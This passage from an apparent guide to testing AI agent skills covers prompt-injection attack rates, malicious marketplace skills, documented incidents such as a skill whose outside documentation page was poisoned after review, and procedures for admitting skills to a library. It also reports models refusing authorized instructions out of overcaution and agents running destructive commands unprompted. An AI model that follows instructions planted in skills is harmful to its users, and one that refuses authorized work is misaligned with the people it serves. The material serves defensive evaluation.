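A model can also have a low attack rate because it is less capable. Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rates in the table but completed only 65% of the tasks. The much older GPT-4 carried out even fewer attacks, mostly because many of the skill files were too long for it to read in full, so a shorter skill would remove that protection.

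A rate for single runs also understates the danger of using a skill repeatedly, because each run gives an attack another chance to succeed and an office may use the same skill every day. Schmotz and colleagues tried 36 of the obvious attacks five times each, varying the skill, the task and the position of the instruction. Gemini 3 Flash carried out 83% of the attacks at least once.

Companies have since replaced these models, so the exact rates are out of date. The attacks were also fairly simple, and a determined attacker might succeed more often against the same models.

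### What the defenses cost

Across the 11 models with detailed results, a policy forbidding the action lowered the average success rate of contextual attacks from 42.5% to 30.3%. Even with the policy, the agents took the forbidden action in nearly a third of runs.

The runs with authorization show how often models fail to carry out legitimate instructions. An agent that followed policy perfectly would carry out every authorized instruction and no forbidden ones, a gap of 100 points between the two rates. The largest gap was 29.5 points, for GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. Most models were therefore either fairly obedient or fairly suspicious under both policies, and none was good at telling authorized instructions from forbidden ones.

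Opus 4.5 even carried out a larger share of forbidden instructions (7.2%) than authorized ones (1.4%). In one run, it set up a code repository as the user had asked but refused an approved setup step because it mistook the company's policy for part of an attack. The researchers suspect that the authorization made the model warier, and rewording the policy several times didn't reliably help.

Screening skills in advance had a similar drawback. Seven models read skills and judged whether to recommend them. They accepted 88% to 99% of clean skills and only 4% to 35% of those with an added attack. But when a policy had authorized the added instruction, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 still rejected every skill.

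### How many public skills are malicious

Published estimates range from about a quarter of public skills to fewer than one in 500, because they count different things.

The high figure is a count of risky patterns. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, collected 42,447 skills from two marketplaces in December 2025. They removed duplicates, very short files and skills that no longer existed, then scanned the remaining 31,132 with fixed rules and language models, without running them. The scan flagged 26.1%:

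| Most serious pattern in the skill | Skills | Share of those scanned |
|---|---|---|
| Low severity, such as using outside software without fixing its version | 3,985 | 12.8% |
| Medium severity, such as sending data to an outside address | 2,522 | 8.1% |
| High severity, such as deliberately obscured code | 1,619 | 5.2% |

The researchers describe these as "patterns warranting review", not as confirmed attacks. Legitimate skills can match these patterns too. A backup skill has to send data somewhere, and a skill for testing security may have to look for passwords. In a smaller sample, the scan flagged 67% of security skills, and a manual check of 60 flagged ones found that about two-thirds behaved like legitimate tools.

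When the researchers read the 87 riskiest skills, they found clear signs of malice in 23. That is only 0.07% of the skills scanned, but they didn't read the others as closely. Also, 17% of the original collection had disappeared before the analysis, perhaps partly because someone had removed malicious ones.

Li, Wu and colleagues later misreported the survey, calling prompt injection its most common finding. Prompt injection was the rarest of the four categories, at 0.7%, and the most common was patterns that could send data out, at 13.3%.

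Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, obtained much stronger evidence by running the suspicious skills. They used the same two marketplaces in January 2026 and ran each candidate in an isolated container stocked with fake keys. Two researchers then reviewed everything that had behaved suspiciously:

| Stage | Skills | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Collected | 98,380 | 100% |
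| Matched a suspicious pattern | 4,287 | 4.4% |
| Behaved suspiciously when run | 762 | 0.8% |
| Confirmed as malicious | 157 | 0.16% |

Fewer than 4% of the skills with a suspicious pattern turned out to be malicious, so counting every pattern match as malware would greatly exaggerate the problem. But the 157 malicious skills found are a minimum, because each run was limited to 60 seconds and a skill that waits for a particular date or file could have looked harmless. The marketplaces removed all 157 after the researchers reported them.

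A single actor had published 54% of the confirmed skills, and other collections are just as lopsided. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examines 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, the main marketplace for the OpenClaw agent, and 86% of them used the same trick, a fake piece of required software. *Technical Report* (2026) confirmed 76 malicious skills by hand in the same marketplace, but it counted republished copies separately, and its researchers didn't have time to check every flagged skill. These totals are a poor guide to the number of attackers, and they don't measure a user's chance of installing a malicious skill, which depends on how often people download each one.

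The worst cases for measuring added value are malicious skills that appear to do a useful job. In *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026), human reviewers reached a verdict on 238 flagged skills. They judged 83% malicious and about 6% more to be tools for attacking or testing systems, which can have honest uses. Eighty-two skills hid their harmful part inside legitimate-looking functions. Such a skill can have a positive lift if those functions work.

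Li, Wu and colleagues report that the security company Air Security scanned 142,836 published skills and found that 17,822 (12.5%) relied on outside sources of instructions that users had no reason to trust. People had installed those skills 6.7 million times. Many of the people who wrote these skills are probably honest, and the scan didn't find that the sources were doing harm. But the skills expose users to future attacks, because whoever controls such a source can change the agent's behavior even after the user has reviewed and tested the skill.

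### Marketplace incidents

Li, Wu and colleagues also collected documented incidents. Two of the five below were criminal campaigns, and security researchers staged the others to show what was possible:

| Date | What happened | Who did it |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | A skill for making GIFs ran ransomware while giving the agent normal output | Researchers |
| January–February 2026 | At least 1,184 malicious skills appeared on ClawHub, in a campaign to steal passwords, keys and cryptocurrency wallets | Criminals |
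| February 2026 | A supposed testing skill copied a developer's entire codebase to an outside server | Researchers |
| June 2026 | A skill that had passed review gave its makers control of more than 26,000 agents | Researchers |
| July 2026 | A skill on the marketplace skills.sh stole login credentials from developers' machines, with over 1.7 million installations | Criminals |

The ClawHub campaign, known as ClawHavoc, used 12 accounts, one of which published 677 of the skills. The attackers also inflated download counts and ratings, and one malicious skill reached the top of its category. Popularity is therefore weak evidence of safety. The number of real victims may also be lower than the 1.7 million figure suggests, because that campaign manipulated its popularity too.

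After someone reported the July skill, the platforms removed it within 12 hours. Copies remained in other repositories and on the machines of people who had already installed it, because the format has no way to recall a skill.

The June demonstration is the most troubling for testers because the skill's files contained nothing harmful during review. The files directed the agent to an outside documentation page, and the researchers added the attack to that page later. The skill passed every scanner that examined it. It would also have passed a paired trial on the day of the review, even one with a perfect check for harmful actions.

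### Three separate scores

A joint evaluation of usefulness and safety needs at least three scores:

- **Benign task success:** the pass rate on ordinary tasks, with and without the skill.
- **Harmful actions:** the share of runs in which the agent does something forbidden, with and without the skill.
- **Wrongly refused instructions:** the share of legitimate instructions that the agent declines to follow.

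The tester should write down which actions are forbidden and which are authorized before any runs, since the same upload can be either. The tester should also measure harm in runs without the skill, because agents sometimes do dangerous things on their own. When Kevin and colleagues reviewed their recorded runs, they found destructive commands, access to folders outside the permitted area, and text that looked like secrets. They recommend a separate security score so that such failures stay visible when the task appears to have gone well.

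The third score is necessary because an agent that refuses everything never does any harm. To calculate it, the grader has to check whether the agent declined an instruction or just overlooked it. In Skill-Inject, an agent that didn't carry out an authorized instruction could have done either.

Here are invented results for the expense skill. In this version, a faulty cleanup step deletes the original receipts in one run out of 200:

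| Setup | Tasks passed | Runs with a harmful action | Legitimate instructions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skill | 50% | 0% | none to refuse |
| Skill | 80% | 0.5% | 2% |
| Skill, with a strict warning to the agent | 62% | 0% | 30% |

A score that averages the share of tasks passed with the share of runs without harm would put the skill that deletes receipts well ahead. The agent would get (50 + 100) / 2 = 75 points with no skill, (80 + 99.5) / 2 = 89.75 with the skill, and 81 with the warning added.

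In the average, one deleted folder counts no more than one failed workbook. An office can redo a failed workbook, but it may never recover the receipts in a deleted folder. An office that processes 200 workbooks a month should expect to lose about one folder a month. The separate figures show this risk. The report should also describe each harmful action, because a leaked password is a very different problem from a deleted temporary file.

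### When a test finds no harm

A test with no harmful actions doesn't show that the rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent runs all go well is

(1 − p)ⁿ

With a rate of 3% and 100 runs, this is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. A clean result in 100 runs is therefore still compatible with a true rate of about 3%, by the usual 95% standard. A good shortcut for the upper limit is 3 divided by the number of runs:

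| Runs, all without harm | Highest rate still compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 100 | about 3% |
| 1,000 | about 0.3% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |

The skill that deletes receipts in one run out of 200 has a 61% chance of deleting none in a 100-run test. Ruling out a rate of harm above 0.1% takes 3,000 clean runs, which would cost about $20,000 at the *SkillsBench* price for Opus 4.7 with skills in Claude Code. Most tests of lift use far fewer runs, so they provide very little evidence about rare harm.

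The formula also assumes that the test runs resemble real use. If a skill misbehaves only when it finds a real customer database, any number of test runs without one will be clean. Varying the dates, files and accounts in the test helps, but a tester can't try everything. Even after many clean runs, it is therefore still necessary to read the skill's files and limit what the agent can reach.

### Checking what the agent leaves behind

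When Kevin and colleagues tested a skill for removing secrets, as described earlier, the final answer scored perfectly even though a planted credential remained in an intermediate file. The lift on accuracy and goal accuracy was zero, so neither measure revealed the leak.

A review of the skill's files hadn't caught the problem either. The skill passed all 11 checks and scored 89 out of 100, but nobody had run the security scan, and the code checks missed the script at fault. A grader therefore has to inspect every file the agent leaves, including temporary ones.

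A skill can affect more than files. Liu, Chen and colleagues also recorded network traffic and the requests that programs made to the operating system. Their fake keys made theft easier to recognize, because no legitimate skill would need to send one to an unknown server. A tester can use the same methods in both conditions of a paired trial and compare the records.

The trajectory shows that the agent ran a script and what the script printed, but it may not show which files the script opened or where it sent them. Asking the agent wouldn't help either, because in many Skill-Inject runs it hadn't read the script before running it. The container or the operating system therefore has to record what the script does.

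A skill can also cause harm after the run ends. If it can write files, it can add its own instructions to CLAUDE.md or a similar file, and the agent will follow them in later sessions even after the user deletes the skill. The tester should compare those files before and after each run and save the differences before deleting the container.

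## Admitting new skills to a library

An agent can write a new skill after every task, so a library can grow much faster than anyone can test it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) lists this as an open problem because low-quality skills pile up and make good ones harder to find. A company with a shared library therefore needs a rule for deciding which new skills its agents may use.

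### Skills that agents write for themselves

A *self-written skill* is one that a model wrote from its own knowledge or past runs, without expert curation. Li and colleagues tested such skills with three combinations of model and harness. For each task, one agent session received the task's instruction and Anthropic's skill for writing skills, and was told to write something reusable and not to solve the task. A fresh session then attempted the task with only the new skills available.

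| Agent | No skill | Self-written skills | Benchmark's skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0% | 34.9% (−8.1 pp) | 61.2% (+18.2 pp) |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 46.8% | 35.5% (−11.3 pp) | 66.5% (+19.7 pp) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 24.5% (−11.5 pp) | 60.8% (+24.8 pp) |

These losses are too large to be mostly due to chance. Some runs with self-written skills are missing, but they could account for at most 1.1 points of the loss for each of the first two agents (three of 261 runs missing) and 3.1 points for Gemini (eight missing).

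Li and colleagues found three causes in the trajectories:

- Agents in Codex and Gemini CLI often didn't find the skills, as described earlier.
- Writing the skill got in the way of the task. In Claude Code, both sessions shared one trial. On a task about converting a 3D model, the first session had already made a correct file, but it put the file in a temporary folder because it had orders not to solve the task. The trial ended while it was still writing SKILL.md.
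- Agents trusted bad skills. A self-written skill for reading vital signs from radar had a script whose plausibility limits were too loose to catch its own implausible output. It also left out a cross-check that the expert's skill includes.

Their other example of a bad skill, from the 3D-scan task, is weaker because the maintainers later changed the verifier to accept that skill's assumption about units.

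These causes don't fully explain the results. An agent that never opens a skill should score about the same as the baseline, not 11 points below it. In Codex and Gemini CLI, the skills were ready before the scored runs began, so writing them couldn't take time away from the task. Li and colleagues chose trajectories with extreme results to read, so bad skills may have done more damage in the runs they didn't read.

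The writers in this experiment also had to give advice on tasks they hadn't completed. Skills written from experience can do better, as when Jiang and colleagues gave an agent a skill based on five successful runs. *SkillLearnBench* (2026) reports that skills from several learning methods reliably beat having no skill, although the best method closed only about 45% of the gap to human-written skills. Agents can't reliably solve the benchmark's tasks without a skill, so there was plenty of room to improve. On open-ended tasks, the learned skills sometimes lowered performance.

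### How a mistake spreads

Suppose an agent wrongly concludes that parking receipts belong under the cost code for travel, and writes this into a skill. It then codes next month's receipts that way. Later it reviews its old workbooks for lessons, sees parking under travel every time, and writes the same rule into another skill. Deleting the first skill would now leave the second skill and the old workbooks in place.

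Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this *error reproduction*. They first tested how much a wrong rule matters by itself. GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of skills for 30 tasks in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps. The skills in each pair had the same purpose, but one contained a correct rule and the other an incorrect one. The model Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded on 23% of tasks with no skills, 40% with the skills containing correct rules and 20% with those containing incorrect rules.

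Those rates correspond to about 7, 12 and 6 successes on 30 tasks. The harmful skills reduced successes by one, which could easily be chance. Even the gain of five falls just short of statistical significance if the model attempted each task once. The experiment also tested only the immediate effect of a wrong rule, not whether the rule came back later.

Wang and colleagues flagged a stored lesson as harmful if runs that retrieved it had a success rate at least 5 percentage points lower than other runs. In most of the six settings they tested, lessons drawn from runs that had retrieved a flagged lesson were more likely to be flagged themselves. This is consistent with harmful lessons leading to more harmful lessons, but an agent may retrieve certain lessons mainly on hard tasks, which would produce the same pattern. They don't treat the result as proof of causation.

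Their experiment on storing lessons is more convincing. Both versions of the agent kept records of past runs and could draw lessons from them for the current task. One version then stored those lessons for later, while the other threw them away:

| Model and benchmark | Lessons stored | Lessons discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, household chores (ALFWorld) | 26.7% | 54.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout, online shopping (WebShop) | 34.0% | 46.3% |
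| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household chores | 92.7% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, online shopping | 47.3% | 54.0% |

Discarding the lessons was better every time, and much better for the weaker model. Untested lessons can still be better than none. In the main experiment, across nine combinations of model and benchmark, an agent that relied on stored lessons averaged 49.0%, compared with about 40.6% for a plain agent with no memory.

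Other studies also find that early mistakes have lasting effects. *SkillFlow* (2026) reports that incorrect early skills can lower performance on later tasks, and that a few well-revised skills work better than many fragmented ones. In *When Self-Evolution Backfires* (2026), new skills began to lower performance once the library passed a certain size. Removing a bad skill afterwards recovered only a small part of the loss, because its reasoning had already been copied into later skills. This supports testing skills before they enter the library.

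Revising a good skill can also damage it. *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026) describes models that repeatedly rewrote expert skills without any feedback on results. Performance fell round after round as the skills lost the content that the model didn't already know. Keeping the expert's wording and marking that content for the agent's attention raised the *SkillsBench* pass rate by an average of 4.8 points over the original skills. A library should therefore keep the old version of a skill until the new one scores higher in a test.

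### Whether accumulated skills add anything

An agent may improve as its library grows for reasons other than the library. *ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 100 tasks in a row in each of five fields, such as law and finance. After each task, the agent saw feedback from the grader and could write or revise skills. Compared with starting fresh on each task, working through the tasks in sequence raised the average score in 14 of 15 combinations of model and field.

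They then added a condition in which the agent kept its earlier context and feedback but couldn't write skills. They tested it with two models in three fields:

| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| Each task on its own | 0.469 |
| Earlier context and feedback, no skill library | 0.585 |
| Earlier context and feedback, with a skill library | 0.582 |

The skill library added nothing on average. Comparing only the first and last rows would have credited it with 0.113 points that came from context and feedback. Skills raised the score in five of six comparisons on tasks with one exact answer, but agents did better without them in five of six comparisons on open-ended tasks graded with a rubric.

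This comparison doesn't fully show how much skills help in ordinary work, because an office worker who starts a new session for next month's workbook may not have the context of the last hundred tasks but will still have the skill. It does suggest that agents aren't yet good at turning experience into general procedures. The weaker model, GPT-4o, wrote more skills than GPT-5.3-Codex but used them less.

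### Methods that test skills before keeping them

Several systems get good results from self-written skills by testing them first. *GRASP* (2026) accepts a change to the library only if it passes a test on tasks held back for that purpose. On a benchmark of medical tasks, the agent scored 88.8%. Two versions that used the same amount of computation on test runs but ignored the results scored 70.8% and 67.2%, so most of the difference came from using the results to decide which changes to accept, not from the extra computation.

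Testing alone wasn't enough, however. When the researchers added the same test to five other learning methods, none scored above 62.2%. They attribute the remaining difference to the design of GRASP's library, which has a size limit and lets the system edit old skills as well as add new ones.

*Skill-V* (2026) combines new skills with tested revisions of old ones. With the same trained model, the agent scored 95.3% on household chores using the final library and 89.0% using the starting one. *MultiEvoSkill* (2026) uses five checks to decide which changes to keep, and removing any one of them lowered the score by between 1.5 and 14.7 points. In *SKILL.nb* (2026), removing either the checks or the later cleanup of the library led to more regressions.

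In all of these tests, researchers evaluated their own systems on benchmarks with clear criteria for success or failure. A company whose agents write reports may not have such a reliable signal. It can use a model's judgment instead, but the results are mixed. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 review each new skill before storing it, success on the shopping tasks rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. But when they added the approved skills to their agent that discards its lessons, its success fell from 56.0% to 44.0%.

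Chettupalli and Dingari designed a test for public registries, which have to judge skills written by strangers. The test checks the evidence as runs come in and stops once a skill has passed or is unlikely to pass. In one study, it rejected all five published skills at a total cost of $1.29 with Claude Haiku 5.5. One was a mathematics skill with a measured lift of −18.8 points with Haiku and −19.6 with a Nemotron model.

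A refused skill may still be useful. Another skill failed with Nemotron after the test reached its spending limit, and Chettupalli and Dingari say this isn't evidence that the skill doesn't help. Their studies show that such a test can work cheaply on short tasks, but they don't show how many published skills should pass.

### Checks that only read the document

Reading a skill takes much less work than running it. Kevin and colleagues scored 145 skills using about fifty fixed rules and a model judge. The rules checked structure, such as whether the skill has a description of suitable length and whether its script files exist. The judge rated qualities that rules can't measure, such as whether the instructions are clear. For example, "Handle errors appropriately" satisfies a rule that checks for advice about errors, but a judge can mark it down for omitting how to handle them.

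They compared the two scores with each other and, for 62 skills, with the lift in live runs. The measure is a rank correlation, which is 1 if two scores put the skills in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The interval in the first row is calculated from the number of skills:

| Comparison | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Structure score and judge's score | 0.14 | −0.02 to 0.30 |
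| Structure score and lift | −0.02 | −0.27 to 0.23 |
| Judge's score and lift | −0.03 | −0.27 to 0.22 |

Neither score predicted lift. The intervals are wide enough to allow a weak relationship, which the data could hide because the measured lifts were noisy and most structure scores were close together, with a standard deviation of 4.9 on a 100-point scale. But even a correlation of 0.2 would be far too weak for choosing between skills.

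The rules may explain why. Nearly every skill lost points for omitting a list of its tools (99.3%), a section on limitations (97.9%) and its author's name (97.2%). These details help people maintain a library, but an agent doesn't need the author's name to fill in a workbook.

Document checks are still worth running because they can find a leaked password, a dangerous command or a missing script within seconds. Their results can justify rejecting a skill or sending it back, but not concluding that it helps.

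### Estimating quality from similar skills

In *SkillCT*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) scored 4,098 public skills on nine qualities. Three of the scores come from the skill's text alone. Four come from asking models to apply the skill, for instance to see whether different models make similar plans. The last two come from human-assisted ratings of whether the steps fit the skill's purpose and whether its scope is sensible.

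For a new skill, the method calculates the three text scores directly. It then finds the eight most similar skills in the collection, by comparing their words, and averages their other six scores, giving more weight to closer matches. Nobody has to run the new skill. Sun and colleagues tested this on 820 skills that they had left out of the collection:

| Quality | Correlation between estimate and full assessment |
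|---|---|
| Refusing requests outside the skill's scope | 0.72 |
| Steps that fit the skill's purpose | 0.48 |
| Sensible scope | 0.44 |
| Stable behavior when the request is reworded | 0.35 |
| Efficiency | 0.33 |
| Similar behavior across models | 0.25 |

The average is 0.43, an improvement over the 0.16 from a method that gives every skill its category's average score. However, the estimates are poor for most of the qualities that depend on how agents behave.

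The larger problem is that the full assessment, which the estimates are meant to predict, doesn't compare runs with and without the skill, so even a perfect estimate of it might not predict lift. For example, "Similar behavior across models" measures whether four models agree that the skill applies, plan a similar number of steps and choose the same tools, so they would get full marks even if they all followed the same wrong rule.

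Similarity is also a bad way to catch small but serious errors. If someone copies a good expense skill and changes one cost code, or adds a line that uploads the receipts, nearly all the words stay the same, so the copy would get almost the same estimates as the original.

Sun and colleagues also revised skills to raise their scores. The average task success of two models then rose from 89.6% to 96.0%, and the models took fewer steps. The scores may be useful for editing, but the experiment didn't include skills that a model had revised without seeing the scores, so ordinary editing might have done as well.

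### An admission procedure

NVIDIA puts its own skills through three stages before publishing them: a scan for safety and structure, a check for overlap with other skills, and live runs with and without the skill. A company could extend this into five steps, with the cheapest first:

1. Scan the document and all its files for secrets, dangerous commands, broken links and near-copies of existing skills. Record the exact version. If the skill sends the agent to an outside page for instructions, copy the page into the folder or refuse the skill.
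2. Run a paired trial in a sandbox, with fake credentials and a separate check for harmful actions. Use tasks that the skill's writer hasn't seen. For a self-written skill, leave out the runs it came from.
3. Repeat the trial with the existing library in both conditions. Also rerun some tasks that belong to similar skills, in case the new one draws the agent away from them.
4. Release the skill to a few users with limited permissions, log what it does, and keep a way to withdraw it. For self-written skills, also record which past runs used them, so that a withdrawal can include any skills based on those runs.
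5. Test again after a change to the skill, the model or the harness.

The company should set the passing mark before the trial, including the smallest lift worth having and the harmful actions that lead to rejection. Some of these steps have much better evidence behind them than others:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Scan | Scans find real flaws and some attacks. Passing one doesn't predict lift, and the Skill-Inject tests showed that model reviewers still accept some malicious skills. |
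| Paired trial | The best supported step. In GRASP, acting on the test results clearly improved the agent. |
| Test beside other skills | Several experiments found that neighboring skills change the result. None of them tested whether this step leads to a better library. |
| Limited release | Engineering judgement, taken from ordinary software practice. |
| Test after changes | Lift clearly varies with the model and harness. How often to repeat the test is a matter of judgement. |

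No study has tested the whole procedure against a simpler one. A small team might reasonably skip the third step for its first few skills, since the library has few other skills for them to interfere with. Good performance doesn't justify skipping the security checks, because a malicious skill can also have a high lift.

### What it costs to test a library

The run count for a library is the count for one skill, given earlier, times the number of skills. For two conditions, 20 skills, 2 agents, 10 cases per skill and 3 attempts per case, that is

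2 × 20 × 2 × 10 × 3 = 2,400 runs

If both agents cost as much as Opus 4.7 in Claude Code did in *SkillsBench*, the total is about $14,300, or roughly $700 per skill. Repeating every run with the rest of the library present doubles the cost and brings the number of runs to 4,800. Each model update may require another round.

Even 2,400 runs are too few to measure modest lifts, because each skill has only ten cases per agent. If outcomes with and without the skill differ in 20% of pairs, the smallest lift a test would reliably detect is about 40 pp with one attempt per case and, at best, 23 pp with three. Thirty different cases with one attempt each would take the same number of runs and reliably detect a lift of about 23 pp. Detecting a lift of 10 pp for every skill and agent would take about 160 cases per skill, or 12,800 runs in all.

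A company can save money by testing in rounds. A first round with ten cases, one agent and one attempt takes 400 runs for the 20 skills. But a skill with a true lift of 10 pp would show no gain in more than a third of such tests, so the first round should remove only skills that are clearly broken or harmful. Later rounds should test the rest on new cases.

Repeated submissions need a limit too, because a useless skill can eventually pass by luck. Chettupalli and Dingari designed their test to resist this. A simpler precaution is to count earlier attempts and require stronger evidence for each new one.

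### Testing again and removing skills

A skill can pass every test and later become harmful without anyone editing it. *When Non-Adversarial Noise Hurts Learning* (2026) describes an agent that learned skills in a tidy environment, where it solved 14 of 50 tasks. It solved only 9 when the researchers added misleading material to the files. Without the skills, it solved 16 of the 50 altered tasks. In one case, the agent with the skills stopped after 13 steps instead of 21, relying on an assumption that an added file had made false. The gap between 9 and 16 could partly be chance, but it shows why a test set needs some tasks with misleading material in the files.

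After a model improves, an old skill can also lower its performance, which is worse than the shrinking lift described earlier. *SkillForge* (2026) calls this "delayed obsolescence" and reports that the most common cause was a rigid procedure the improved agent no longer needed.

It's harder to tell when a skill has become unnecessary. If a new model scores 90% without the skill, it may have learned what the skill teaches, or the test tasks may never have needed the skill. To distinguish these cases, *Beyond Gain* (2026) gives the same tasks to other models, called witnesses, and counts a task only if at least one witness scores more than 0.1 higher with the skill. The new model scored at least 0.8 without help on 424 tasks, but only 53% of them met this condition. For the other 47%, the high score was weak evidence that the model had outgrown the skill.

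How often agents use a skill is a poor guide to whether to remove it. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) describes a library that deleted its least-used skills when it ran out of space. As the agent moved on to new kinds of mathematics problem, it got worse at the earlier ones. An office that followed the same rule might delete its skill for preparing the annual accounts because it uses that skill only once a year.

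A skill with a near-zero average effect may also be worth keeping, because it can help on some tasks and hurt on others. *Not All Skills Help* gives the example of a rule that makes an agent check names against a contact list before requesting money. Its average effect was −0.03, but it raised scores by 0.50 on tasks about shared expenses and lowered them by 0.67 on tasks that involved only one app. Hiding skills from the tasks they would hurt improved results by 10.7%, while reorganizing the library and retiring skills that did nothing added only 2.9%. For a rule like this, the skill's author should first try a narrower description, then repeat the trial on both kinds of task.
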